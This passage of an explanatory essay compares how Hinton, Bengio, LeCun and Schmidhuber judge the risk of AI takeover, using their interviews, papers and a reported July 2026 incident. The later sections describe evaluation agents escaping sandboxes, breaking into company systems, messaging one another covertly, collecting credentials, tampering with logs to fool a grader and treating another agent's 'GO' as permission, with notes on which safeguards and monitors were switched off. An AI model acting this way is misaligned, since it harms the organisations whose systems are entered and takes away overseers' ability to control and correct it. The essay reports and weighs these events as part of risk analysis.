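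The proposed drives also weaken LeCun's claim about dominance. He told Fridman, as he had argued in 2019, that a machine will want to dominate only if someone hard-wires the desire. He may well be right that nobody will do that, since companies have good reasons to make obedient products. But a machine with hard-wired hunger could seek control in order to stay charged. LeCun needs to show that the guardrails would outweigh this motive, and the 2022 paper gives no detailed argument that they would.

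### The jet engine analogy

LeCun expects engineers to make mistakes with AI guardrails and correct them. In June 2023 he said that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had built one. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) also quotes him as saying that AI will run in a data centre with an off switch, and that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it".

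He told Fridman that nobody invented a general principle for making jet engines safe. Engineers refined the design for decades, until a plane with two engines could fly halfway round the world. Engine makers don't treat safety as a separate job, because improving an engine also makes it safer. He expects the same of AI, and called it "ridiculous" to think that getting the guardrails slightly wrong would kill us all.

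LeCun is right that nobody can design every safety feature for a machine that doesn't exist yet. But the aircraft industry learned partly from disasters. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners in service, broke up in flight. Investigators found that repeated flights had weakened the metal, and manufacturers changed their designs. The crashes killed everyone on board, but other people could still investigate, whereas the AI accident that worries Hinton and Bengio might leave nobody able to do so.

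Jet engines also can't detect when they are being tested, while Bengio's 2026 safety report found that AI models were getting better at doing so. Regulators have to certify an engine before it carries passengers, so manufacturers don't decide alone whether it is safe. The analogy therefore supports Hinton's approval system better than it supports leaving safety to developers.

LeCun responds to the danger of a single fatal accident by arguing that progress will be gradual. He expects machines as clever as a cat or a parrot before machines as clever as a person, with people improving the guardrails at each stage. He also thinks no one will stay far ahead, because new ideas spread quickly. He told Fridman that others had reproduced AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, within three months. If one AI goes rogue, he says, "my smart AI police" will stop it. He had joked about the same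 plan in 2016, but with far fewer machines on the good side.

In *Munk AI debate* (2023), written after LeCun had argued about extinction on stage, Byrnes points out that good AIs can't police bad ones if nobody knows how to build good ones. He describes LeCun as holding that AI poses no existential threat because people will solve the problem. An outsider could similarly say that fire is no great threat to a city with a fire brigade. The brigade's chief shouldn't think that way, and LeCun is in a similar position to the chief because he is one of the people who would have to solve the problem.

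AI progress can also be gradual but faster in some skills than in others. LeCun told Fridman that intelligence is a collection of skills that you can't rank on a single scale. That is a good point, but it makes his comparisons to cats and parrots less reassuring. An AI might be worse than a cat at crossing a cluttered room and better than most people at breaking into computers, so people who wait for an AI with all the abilities of a cat could miss a dangerous one.

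### How have his forecasts done?

LeCun's 2024 claim that LLMs "certainly can't plan" now looks wrong. LLM agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which requires them to break the work into steps, test the results and try something else when a step fails.

His account looks even weaker in mathematics. AI has now proved major theorems, even though one wrong step can ruin a proof, so errors don't have to accumulate as the simple formula predicts.

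LeCun has adjusted what he says about AI's abilities. In May he told Axios that AI was "still not very good at reasoning", according to the trade publication Capacity. In Seoul on 12 October he said that current AI mostly replays accumulated human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development, 박 reports. That exception is a big one because AI developers write software and hackers attack it. An AI that is good at software could be dangerous even if it is mediocre at everything else.

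LeCun could reply that today's best systems aren't pure LLMs. He told Manyika that some systems have an LLM produce many possible answers and a second network choose the best, which he regards as a primitive form of the search he had said was missing. That reply seems fair, but if developers can get new theorems from LLMs by adding search and more training, LLMs were a much better starting point than he suggested.

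Visual and spatial tasks fit his account better. In 蒋's article, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says LLMs often make mistakes when someone uploads a map and asks questions about it. She took LeCun's side in the 2023 debate about extinction, but she isn't convinced by his remedy. She says it isn't clear what a world model should include, or whether having one would give a machine general intelligence.

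Robots still struggle with many of the tasks LeCun said would be hard for them. In 2024 he pointed out that LLMs could pass the bar exam, but no AI could learn to drive in 20 hours, as a teenager can, or learn to clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher after being shown once, as a ten-year-old can. 蒋 gives folding clothes as another example of a task that exposes the weaknesses of LLMs.

Poor robotics makes extinction harder to bring about, at least for now, because an AI that killed everyone would need robots to maintain its power stations or it would soon lose its electricity. It offers less protection against an AI that takes control through computers and the people who use them, which is closer to what Hinton fears.

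It is too early to judge LeCun's dates for human-level AI. According to Byrnes, LeCun said in 2023 that it might arrive in five to 20 years, though not through LLMs. Bengio gave the same range for superhuman AI at the time, so their dates were closer than their public disagreement suggested. In March 2024 LeCun told Fridman that it would take "at least a decade and probably much more", meaning 2034 or later.

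### Seoul and AMI Labs

In Seoul, LeCun combined his reassurance about AI takeover with a pitch for world models. According to Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, he said that LLMs don't reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions, and that Korea could help develop a replacement because of its strength in manufacturing. He also told reporters that developers can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers.

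That last remark seems to conflict with his 2024 comments to Fridman that people who called LLMs uncontrollable were right and that fine-tuning could never cover every prompt. Perhaps he now thinks fine-tuning is good enough for systems he considers too weak to threaten humanity. If so, he is relying more on their weakness than on the fine-tuning.

AMI Labs is LeCun's attempt to show that there is a better way. AMI stands for advanced machine intelligence, and LeCun pronounces it like the French word for "friend", as he says in a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. The company raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round, at a valuation of more than €3 billion, according to The Asia Business Daily's *FuturePlay Invests in AI Luminary Yann LeCun's "AMI Labs"*. Its chief executive, Alex LeBrun, previously co-founded a healthcare AI company. Hwang reports that AMI plans to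 work on healthcare, industrial automation and robotics.

AMI Labs' research is promising but a long way from human-level intelligence. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that papers from LeCun's circle in late May supported what JEPA is designed to learn, but also showed that current models are brittle. In July, AMI's Pascale Fung argued at a machine learning conference that JEPA has a structural advantage over world models that generate images, according to 雷峰网's *AMI Labs 冯雁*. Other developers are still working on models that reconstruct pixels, and both approaches are attracting researchers who see "too many limitations" in language models, as ABC News (2026) puts it in *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*.

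Two days after LeCun spoke in Seoul, AMI researcher Quentin Garrido proposed combining a world model with a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and instructions directly into movements. The network would choose movements quickly, while the world model predicted their results. 김 (2026), in *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다*, reports that Garrido described research in which robots succeeded at 70% of tasks. That would be a respectable result in a laboratory but too unreliable for a factory. Developers often build vision-language-action models on top of language models, so LeCun's replacement for LLMs may contain something very similar to an LLM.

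Outsiders can't easily tell how much further AMI has got. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, lists AMI among the companies that reveal little about their progress. LeCun told Manyika that unpublished work isn't really research, because without outside criticism "you can fool yourself". By that standard, judgment on AMI's claims should wait until it publishes results.

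If AMI succeeds, it will have the parts for a machine that understands the physical world and plans its own actions. LeCun's main reasons for thinking such a machine is far away would then no longer hold, and he would need to tell Byrnes in detail what to put in its cost module.

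## Why does Jürgen Schmidhuber expect superhuman AI without fearing it?

Schmidhuber thinks that intelligence is simple enough for people to build, and that machines will then improve themselves far beyond us. He doesn't expect people to stay in charge in the long run. He isn't afraid of these machines, because he expects them to head into space, where most of the energy and raw materials are, and to take little interest in humans.

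### Ten lines of code

As a teenager in the 1970s, Schmidhuber decided to build a machine that would become much smarter than he was and solve the mysteries of the universe, and then he would retire. Schmidhuber (2024), in *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, recalls that his mother called him crazy. He added that he hadn't retired yet and that the plan was still on track.

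Schmidhuber told the consulting firm BCG, in the interview *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, that the essence of intelligence would fit into about ten lines of pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. He also relied on a trend he traces back to 1941, in which computing gets ten times cheaper every five years. He said the human cortex had about 100,000 times as many connections as the neural networks of the day. Five tenfold price cuts make a factor of 100,000, so he expected networks as large as the cortex to be affordable in 25 years, by 2041.

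But in 2024 he told the Chinese technology outlet Jazzyear that making today's LLMs bigger has little to do with building an AI that learns as people do. He puts more hope in two older ideas of his own.

### A program that proves its own improvements

The first is the Gödel machine, which he has worked on since 2003. It is a design for a program that rewrites its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will help. The program starts with an ordinary method for doing its task, a formal description of itself and its goal, and a proof searcher. The searcher looks for a proof that making a particular change now would serve the goal better than continuing to search. When it finds one, the program makes the change. It can rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher.

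The proof has to include the time it takes to make the change. Suppose a rewrite takes ten hours to install and doubles the program's speed. It would shorten 1,000 hours of remaining work to 510 hours, but lengthen 15 hours of remaining work to 17.5, so it is worth making only in the first case.

The logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of rules powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. A Gödel machine will therefore miss some changes that would have helped. Finding proofs for the others can also take too long. There are about 10³⁰¹ strings of 1,000 bits, so a program that had to try them all in search of a short proof would need far more time than the stars will last.

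Schmidhuber acknowledged this in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, a 2011 interview on the online forum LessWrong. He described a related search method whose fixed overhead becomes negligible if a problem is big enough. He said the only reason not to give up computer science research was that many real problems are too small for the overhead to be negligible.

Researchers have made more progress by giving up on proof. The Darwin Gödel Machine changes its own code and tests the new versions on programming tasks. Sakana AI's *The Next Frontier* (2026) says that Schmidhuber's ideas directly shaped the machine, and announces that he is joining the Tokyo company as chief scientific advisor. But testing works only when the tests are good. *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?* (Schlak, 2026) quotes the researcher Zitong Yang as saying that the real gap is verification,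 because AI isn't yet good enough at judging its own results. Schlak also reports that no AI could yet make a complete, improved copy of itself.

Even a perfect Gödel machine would improve only as measured by its own goal. If it had the same goal as Russell's coffee machine, it would accept a rewrite that made it better at stopping people from switching it off, and it would reject a kinder goal that resulted in less coffee. So the proof requirement protects the machine from bad programming, but people could still be harmed by a badly chosen goal.

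### A reward for learning something

Schmidhuber's second idea, artificial curiosity, gives a machine a reason to explore. In 1990 he described two competing networks, one that chooses actions and one that predicts what will happen. The predictor learns to make fewer errors, while the first network gets a reward for causing them, so it favors actions that lead to situations the predictor can't yet predict.

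Such a machine could spend its life watching static on a television, because nobody can predict static. Schmidhuber's later versions avoid this by rewarding progress instead of error. A learner that finds a pattern in its experience can store the same record in less space, so he measures progress in bits:

reward = bits needed before learning − bits needed after learning

If a record takes 1,000 bits to store before learning and 900 after, the reward is 100. Static gets no reward because it takes 1,000 bits both times. A record that the machine already understands gets no reward either, even if it takes only 50 bits. The machine therefore looks for things it doesn't yet understand but can learn.

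In his 2024 talk, Schmidhuber argued that AIs without the freedom to set their own goals won't become as smart as AIs that have it. He compares AIs that set their own goals to a baby, who learns mostly from its own experiments. If he is right, Bengio's Scientist AI, which has no goals, will be less smart than AIs that set their own.

### Into space

Schmidhuber expects AIs with their own goals to go into space, where most of the resources are. He told Jazzyear that Earth's biosphere receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy. Space is hostile to people but suits well-designed robots.

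To get there, the machines must be able to reproduce. A 3D printer can already print some of its own parts, but it can't make a whole printer. That also takes other machines to mine and refine the materials and assemble the parts, and people to manage the process and make repairs. Schmidhuber expects robots eventually to do all of this, forming what he described to Schlak as a "civilization of machines" that copies and improves itself. He thinks companies will be eager to build it because its owners will become very rich. He expects it to fill the visible universe within a few tens of billions of years.

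In his 2024 talk, he compared this to the origin of life 3.5 billion years ago and said it was a privilege to witness the beginning. The machines that are to colonise the galaxy will need something at least as good as a human hand, but he said in the same talk that no technology comes close to one, and that no robot could do what a twelve-year-old boy can do with a football.

### "Low for the next few months"

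In the LessWrong interview, Schmidhuber rated the chance that badly made AI would wipe out humanity as "low for the next few months". He thought an AI was much more likely to improve itself from human level or below to massively superhuman intelligence within hours or days. He rated that chance as high for the next few decades, mostly because some of his own work seemed "to be almost there".

The interviewer also asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before building it. Schmidhuber replied, quoting one of his papers, that all such attempts "seem doomed". Once someone publishes a practical recipe for self-improving AI, he argued, many users will give their AIs different goals, some in conflict with human ones. Physics and the supply of resources will then determine which goals help AIs to multiply and dominate. As for which values are good, "the survivors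 will define this in hindsight".

This is very close to Hinton's warning that the AIs best at copying themselves will crowd out the rest, but Schmidhuber presents the idea as a fact about the world.

The passage does concede that people may lose control. If humans stayed in charge, they could decide which AIs got resources, whatever those AIs' goals were. It doesn't say that humans will die, and the winning AIs might live elsewhere or have goals we could tolerate. It also doesn't show that the winners' values will be good, because winning doesn't improve a winner's values, even if the winner gets to write the history.

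Two readers raised serious objections in the comments under the interview. One agreed with the passage but was shocked that Schmidhuber hadn't drawn the obvious conclusion that anyone who found the recipe shouldn't publish it. The other saw a contradiction, because if an AI can become massively superhuman within hours, the first to do so might take over before it has rivals, and the competition Schmidhuber describes would never happen. A third reader replied that the world is big and that an AI with no physical means could face many practical obstacles. That may be true, but then Schmidhuber is relying on takeover being slow even though self-improvement is fast.

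### His case for calm after ChatGPT

In May 2023, less than a week after news broke that Hinton had left Google, Schmidhuber told the Guardian that the rise of AI was inevitable but shouldn't be feared. He gave similar interviews that spring and summer and has repeated most of his arguments since.

One reason is that most AI is meant to help people. In his 2024 talk, Schmidhuber estimated that 95% of AI research aims to make human lives easier and 5% to improve weapons. He sees "a tremendous bias" towards good AI because companies want to sell things and people will buy only what they think is good for them. That is a decent reason to expect useful products, but the AI that Hinton and Bengio fear most could easily come from the 95%, like Russell's coffee machine, which was also meant to make someone's life easier.

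The argument also applies only to AIs that people own and sell. Schmidhuber expects the most capable AIs to stop being tools and pursue their own goals, and customers' preferences will have much less influence on them.

Schmidhuber told Hessie Jones in a 2023 Forbes interview that people who use a technology as a weapon soon face the same technology in their opponents' hands. He traced this pattern from sticks and axes to gunpowder, rockets and drones. His favourite comparison, with hydrogen bombs, supports this argument poorly. He says we should worry much more about these bombs than about AI, because they can wipe out most of civilization within two hours without any AI. But no country has a reliable defence against a large hydrogen bomb attack. Nuclear-armed countries have deterred one another partly because their governments want to survive, which might not be true of a terrorist with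 a powerful AI.

The bombs also don't make AI safer, because humanity can face two dangers at once. Schmidhuber told Jazzyear in July 2024 that AI doesn't "currently" pose new existential threats. When asked that November when AI would surpass people in many areas, he said it already had in "many, many fields". He said he wouldn't worry about when it would do so in basically everything, because "that can still take months, if not years".

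He also argues that nobody can stop AI. There is no "us" to make the decision, he says, only eight billion people with different opinions, and each great power fears that the others will get ahead. This is a serious objection to a global pause but not a reason for calm, because being unable to prevent a danger doesn't make it smaller. He may also be too pessimistic about politics. Governments feared falling behind in the nuclear arms race too, yet they have cut the world's stock of warheads by more than 80% since the 1980s. AI would be harder to limit, though, because software is so easy to copy.

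When Jazzyear suggested to Schmidhuber that there may be no room for trial and error with human-level AI, he compared this concern to refusing to have children because a child might become a serial killer. He said that raising babies and AIs in a friendly, rational and responsible way makes them much more likely to benefit society. That fits his 2011 view, since a good upbringing can improve the odds without proving anything. But a serial killer is one person among billions with similar abilities, whereas a superhuman AI could make a million copies of itself and would be more intelligent than its "parents".

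In June 2023 Schmidhuber said there was "no proof that we will be safe forever", though he thought people could guide AI's development for the good of humankind.

### Would they leave us alone?

Schmidhuber's most distinctive reason for not fearing superintelligent AIs is that he expects them to have little interest in us. He told BCG that most beings are mainly interested in others like themselves, as politicians are in politicians and frogs are in frogs, because they can work with or compete against them. People are smarter than ants, he said, but that doesn't mean they are going to kill them, and ants still far outnumber people.

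Humans haven't wiped out ants, but we have destroyed many anthills. In *When Sam Altman Predicts a ‘Superintelligence’ Might Arrive* (2025), an interviewer asks the head of OpenAI about a version of the ant comparison from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI takeover, in which we destroy an anthill without a thought if it's in our way. Indifference would protect us only if AIs never had a use for anything we needed. There are also far fewer of us than there are ants, and we live in places with power stations, mines and good transport, which would be useful to the first self-copying factories.

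The ant comparison also leaves out the fact that people, unlike ants, could switch off an early superintelligence or build a rival to it. Schmidhuber himself says that beings take an interest in their competitors. Digital Watch reports that Hinton thinks AIs could come to see humans as obstacles, and they would have the most reason to do so while they still depended on Earth.

Space makes conflict less likely later on because it has far more resources than Earth, but it doesn't remove the problem. If machines surrounded the Sun with enough solar panels, Earth would go dark even if none of them had considered us. Leaving a gap for our sunlight would reduce their energy supply by less than a billionth. They would probably do it if they cared about us even slightly, but otherwise they would have no reason to.

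It would be better for us if superhuman AIs were a little interested in us, and Schmidhuber sometimes says they will be. The Hindu headlined a 2017 article *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us*, which is almost the opposite of what he told BCG. According to getAbstract's summary of a later interview, he expects many advanced AIs to behave like curious scientists, drawn to the complex patterns in life and civilization. The two views could both be right if most AIs ignored us while a few studied us. In his 2024 talk, he said that AI scientists would be "super interested" in how civilization produced them, but that only specialist AI historians would care about the details.

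Curiosity is still a weak form of protection. Under Schmidhuber's own formula, the reward runs out once the learner has found all the patterns it can. Human life is complicated enough to occupy a historian for a long time, but a superintelligence might find its patterns quickly. Curiosity also doesn't prevent harm, since scientists who are curious about mice still harm them in experiments.

### Surviving and being in charge

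Schmidhuber predicts that AI won't destroy us, and evidence could show that he is wrong. He also thinks that losing our central place is acceptable, which is a judgement about what matters. Someone could share that judgement while thinking his prediction too optimistic. Schmidhuber is much surer that we will lose our central place than that we will be safe.

Schmidhuber has predicted for decades that humans will lose their central place, and Kreye used the prediction as the headline of *Human Beings Will Become Less Important*. In the 2024 talk, Schmidhuber said his long-term hope is for AI to "make the entire cosmos intelligent", and he expects almost all intelligence to exist outside human brains in the "not so distant future". He thinks AI is unlikely to cause human extinction, and he doesn't say that extinction would be acceptable if it helped bring this future about.

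In that talk, a questioner asked Schmidhuber whether he could reassure people who fear that AI might become self-aware and that we could lose control of it. He said he didn't "exactly" have a reassuring message, but didn't think there was much reason to worry. He then explained at length how to build a self-aware machine, which he says his lab has been doing for decades. The machine has pain sensors and a hunger signal that teaches it to recharge its battery. He never returned to the question of control, although Byrnes had already warned about drives like these in LeCun's design.

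Schmidhuber estimates that less than a tenth of the population can already provide everyone's food, housing and heating, and that nearly all other jobs are luxuries. He expects people to keep inventing new jobs, mostly for one another's benefit, while smarter AIs "do their own thing". This future is quite attractive, provided that the AIs don't need the farmland people depend on.

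## On which specific claims do the four disagree?

LeCun disagrees with Hinton and Bengio mainly about whether advanced AI will work against people, and whether people could stop it if it did. Schmidhuber disagrees with Hinton and Bengio about what would happen after that. All four expect superhuman AI eventually, and they disagree less about when it will arrive than you would think from their public arguments.

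### Five steps to a catastrophe

The argument for an AI catastrophe has roughly five steps: superhuman AI arrives within about 20 years, today's methods lead to it, such systems form dangerous subgoals, people fail to contain or correct them, and humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future.

| | Hinton | Bengio | LeCun | Schmidhuber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Superhuman AI within about 20 years** | Yes, and closer than he ever believed | Probably; 5 to 20 years (2023) | Possibly; human level will take "at least a decade and probably much more" (2024) | Probably; "months, if not years" (2024) |
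| **Today's methods lead there** | Probably; digital networks may already learn better than brains | Nobody can rule it out | No; LLMs are a dead end | Not by making LLMs bigger |
| **Dangerous subgoals** | Yes; control helps with almost any goal | Yes, unless developers change how they train AI | Only if people design it badly | AIs will set their own goals, some in conflict with ours |
| **People fail to contain or correct it** | Quite possibly; nobody knows how to keep control | Quite possibly; nobody has a reliable method | No; engineers will improve the safeguards as they go | In the long run, yes |
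| **Catastrophe** | 10–20% chance that AI wipes out humanity | Possible, with extinction as the extreme case | Not worried "at all" | Unlikely; AIs will mostly ignore us |

Hinton's and LeCun's entries in the last row are verdicts on the whole argument, not just on its final step.

The claim about today's methods matters mostly for timing. In his 2024 post *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio wrote that nobody can be sure that one more trick on top of current methods won't be enough. He argued that GPT-4 had the knowledge and AlphaGo could plan, so the missing breakthrough was to combine the two. LLM agents can now plan, so part of that breakthrough has arrived.

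Bengio also argues that AI doesn't need every human ability to become dangerous. If one system matched the best AI researchers, its owner could run hundreds of thousands of copies day and night, and those copies might advance AI from human level to superintelligence within months. They could also work on better robots. If he is right, AI's failure to fill a dishwasher is less reassuring than LeCun suggests.

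Their sharpest disagreement is about guardrails. Bengio imagines an AI with a goal and a safety rule written in ordinary language. If the AI can easily reach the goal while respecting every reading of the rule, there is no problem. Otherwise, it has to search harder and may find a reading that satisfies the rule's wording but defeats its purpose. Suppose a hospital tells an AI to shorten its waiting list without turning any patient away. If the hospital has no spare doctors, the AI might make the booking form so confusing that patients give up.

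LeCun expects engineers to patch guardrails the way people patch laws when companies find loopholes. Bengio doubts we would get many rounds of patching with a superintelligence.

He also doubts LeCun's plan to have good AIs stop bad ones, because the side with more AIs could still lose if attack is easier than defence. His example is a biological weapon, which an attacker can prepare in secret and release before anyone has a cure. People have rarely used such weapons in war, partly because the disease might spread to their own side, a risk that wouldn't deter a rogue AI.

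Schmidhuber's hope that AIs will leave us alone depends on them having little reason to fight us. Bengio points out that deals between people or countries hold only when neither side is confident of defeating the other. That balance might not exist between people and a superintelligence.

### How the differences multiply

Moderate differences multiply, as they do across the steps in Hinton's argument. In this invented example, two people each answer three questions, answering the second and third as if the answer to the one before were yes.

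| Question | Worried person | Calm person |
|---|---|---|
| Will superhuman AI arrive within 20 years? | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Will it form dangerous subgoals? | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Will people fail to stop it, with catastrophic results? | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Overall risk** | **14%** | **0.25%** |

The worried person's risk falls in Hinton's usual range, and the calm person's is nearly 60 times lower. Timing explains the least of this gap. If the calm person accepted only the worried person's answer about timing, the risk would rise from 0.25% to 0.45%, so LeCun could adopt Hinton's dates and still be fairly calm. Accepting only the worried person's answer about subgoals would raise the risk to 2%.

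The answers do affect one another, though. The sooner superhuman AI arrives, the less time people have to work out how to control it, so anyone who starts to expect it sooner should probably also think failure more likely.

### How much risk justifies a delay?

Two people can agree on the size of the risk and still disagree about whether to slow down. Bengio argues in a 2024 post that we should want very strong evidence of safety before we stop worrying, because the worst outcome is so bad. He accepts that delay has a downside. But he says that if quick medical breakthroughs that doubled our life expectancy came with a real risk of everyone dying, it would be better to cure cancer a bit later and spend the time on safety research.

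Critics compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should live as if God exists, because even a small chance of infinite reward or punishment outweighs everything else. With stakes that large, you can justify almost anything. Bengio replies that the chance of an AI catastrophe isn't tiny. In a December 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction-level harm. Bengio says he trusts this figure "to some extent", much as he would trust economists' long-term forecasts.

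His reply is convincing even at much lower odds. A 0.25% chance of killing eight billion people equals 20 million expected deaths, a finite but very large number. Whether a delay is worthwhile still depends on how much it would reduce the risk.

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, so that a one-year delay costs six million lives. Counting only people alive today, the delay is worth it if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than

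6,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.075 percentage points

For someone who puts the risk at 14%, a one-year delay is justified if it removes only about 1/190 of that risk. At 0.25%, the delay would have to remove 30% of the risk, which would be hard to achieve. Counting future generations would make a delay much easier to justify. Still, someone with LeCun's view of the risk can oppose a slowdown without being reckless, especially if nobody has a good plan for the extra year.

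### What happened in July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face tested some of these claims on real machines. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox and break into a piece of test software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents looking for the answers got onto the internet and broke into parts of the company's own research systems, as well as Hugging Face's.

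Many of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898, 198 were tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from that group. The agents had found a way to leave messages for one another, which they weren't supposed to be able to do. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) puts the number of agents at about 1,200 over one week. They posted more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), and divided up the work.

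Most of the agents soon had the answers they needed, but carried on. Some had read that the test's scoring program also checked how an agent had found its answer, so they spent days trying to fool it. Greenblatt reports that they tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI's version of the program didn't make that check, so the extra hacking didn't help them.

Some agents refused to join in. One wrote in its reasoning that the group's behaviour was "clearly unethical". Another agent hesitated because it had no permission to touch Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after treating a fellow agent's message, "GO", as authorisation.

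The attack is good evidence that AI systems can form dangerous subgoals. OpenAI says that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. Nobody had told them to do this. This resembles what Russell described to LeCun in 2019, although the agents were seeking test answers and OpenAI's account gives no sign that they wanted to get rid of anyone.

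The evidence on control is mixed. Agents first got unauthorised internet access in late May, and OpenAI didn't understand how serious the problem was until July, but it could still stop the tests and lock away the main model. Hinton and Bengio fear that a more capable AI would prevent people from correcting a failure like this.

### LeCun blames the sandboxes

LeCun told Forlini that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed", that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, and that such incidents are "totally preventable".

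OpenAI's own account supports him on several points. The company protects its public models with standing instructions, filters and automatic reviewers, but it left these out of the test. It later found that running the test with ChatGPT's usual setup and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to attack computer systems by a factor of more than 100. It also had software that monitors models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but hadn't switched it on for these tests. The software's current version would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

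People made mistakes too. An OpenAI team had noticed agents exchanging messages in late May, but the managers who responded to an outage in early July didn't know how significant this was. Staff fixed the immediate problem and restarted the tests, and within days the agents were sending messages again.

So "totally preventable" is a fair description of this attack. LeCun's claim that the agents did exactly what people had asked them to do is harder to defend. OpenAI had asked them to break into test software, not another company, and this distinction appeared in some agents' reasoning. If he means that the agents pursued the high score they were trained to pursue, he is right, but that is the kind of behavior Russell's coffee machine example illustrates.

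His explanation also weakens his 2019 argument that nobody clever enough to build a dangerous AI would be stupid enough to leave out the safeguards. By his own account, one of the world's leading AI companies has now built a very capable AI and put it in a badly designed box. He could fairly reply that humanity survived, and that the company published its mistakes and engineers are fixing them, which is how he expects AI to become safe.

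### Bengio blames the training

A better sandbox would have kept the agents in, but it wouldn't explain why they tried so hard to get out. Bengio offers what he calls hypotheses about this in his September post. He says that words like "seek" are shorthand for what training produces and don't imply consciousness.

Like his 2025 paper, the post traces some of the models' goals, including self-preservation, partly to the human writing they learn from. Developers then use reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error in which they adjust the network to make rewarded behaviour more likely. They reward it for solving problems with checkable answers, completing tasks in the outside world, and behaving in ways human raters like. The rewards stop when training ends, but the model keeps acting as if they continued.

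On this account, models cheat because they have learned to get high scores by any available means, and better models find more ways to do it. Flattery has the same cause, since raters often prefer to hear that they are right. Agents whose goals overlap also have a reason to work together, even if nobody asks them to. Bengio concludes that such behaviour could become more serious as AI becomes more capable, unless developers change how they train it.

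OpenAI's findings fit this quite well. During a training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and training then reinforced the behaviour. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common. OpenAI believes these began because agents carried over a habit of cooperating that it had trained into them on other tasks. It is more cautious about the attack, saying that the reinforced cheating "may have contributed" to it.

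The agents that refused are harder to explain this way. They had the same kind of training and a similar reason to cheat, so training on human text and human approval must also have taught them some restraint. The large improvement with ChatGPT's ordinary setup suggests that fairly simple measures can help a lot, at least with today's models.

### Hinton says it has already happened

Hinton treats the attack mainly as a sign of how quickly AI is advancing. His October remark that supposed science fiction has "all happened" appeared a day after LeCun, in Seoul, called an AI takeover science fiction. Both remarks can be true, because agents have broken out of a company's test but have not taken over the world. Hinton's point is that calling something science fiction is a poor argument, since people said the same about the breakout.

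In Las Vegas in August, he said that people won't be able to keep control of AI by "just outthinking" it (Egan, 2026, *Godfather of AI*). He also said that an attacker needs to succeed only once, whereas a defender has to succeed every time.

A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose 1,200 agents each make one attempt to escape, and the sandbox stops 99.9% of attempts. The chance that at least one gets out is

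1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

A sandbox that lets through only a tenth as many attempts would reduce this to 11%. Keeping the original sandbox but making agents a hundred times less likely to try would reduce it to about 1%. This assumes the attempts are independent. The real agents shared what they found, so a single success could let many others out.

LeCun's and Bengio's explanations can therefore both be right. Training largely determines how often and how hard the agents try, and the sandbox determines how many of their attempts succeed. A sensible company would work on both, and OpenAI says it is doing so.

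### What should happen next?

If LeCun is right, escapes should become rare as companies build better sandboxes, even if models keep improving. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack, doesn't expect this. She told Axios that relying on secure test environments alone is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and will try their hardest to find the remaining holes. She compared the July agents to students who steal an answer key and then try to swap the surveillance footage.

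One weakness of the investigation is that the researchers had so much material that they relied on AI agents to analyse it, including one that had taken part in the attack. They don't think that agent deceived them, but they can't be sure.

Later events have so far favoured Cotra and Bengio. Ma reports that OpenAI disclosed more hacks in September, some of which happened after it had added safeguards. Egan reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed over the summer that their own agents had hacked into other organisations' systems, and that Britain's AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's most advanced model had used fake identities to deceive people without being told to. LeCun can still say that the whole industry is bad at security. He gave Forlini his verdict after OpenAI's September disclosure, which evidently hadn't changed his mind.

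Bengio's explanation implies that more capable models will cheat more ambitiously as long as developers keep rewarding them in the same way. This prediction will be hard to test because companies are changing their training and their sandboxes at the same time. If there are few incidents in 2027, LeCun and Bengio could both claim to have been right. Companies could help by publishing how often their agents try to escape as well as how often they succeed.

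Schmidhuber's argument that companies want to sell useful products suggests a more optimistic forecast. Customers don't want an agent that might break into someone else's computers, so companies have a strong reason to fix the problem. But the main model in July was internal and had no customers, and market pressure does less to protect outsiders from models like it.

Hinton has made the boldest forecast. Landymore (2026), in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*, quotes him as saying in November that "either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl". He means an AI-powered attack on energy systems, the kind of serious incident he expects governments to wait for before acting. He thinks people could recover from it.

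If nothing like this happens by the end of 2027, Hinton will have been wrong about the date again. If it does happen, it may not resolve much of the disagreement, because his forecast includes attacks directed by people. If a hostile government used AI to cause a blackout, that would show that AI is a powerful weapon, which LeCun accepted in 2019. But it would be little evidence about whether AI will attack everyone without being directed to.

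### Mothers and guardrails

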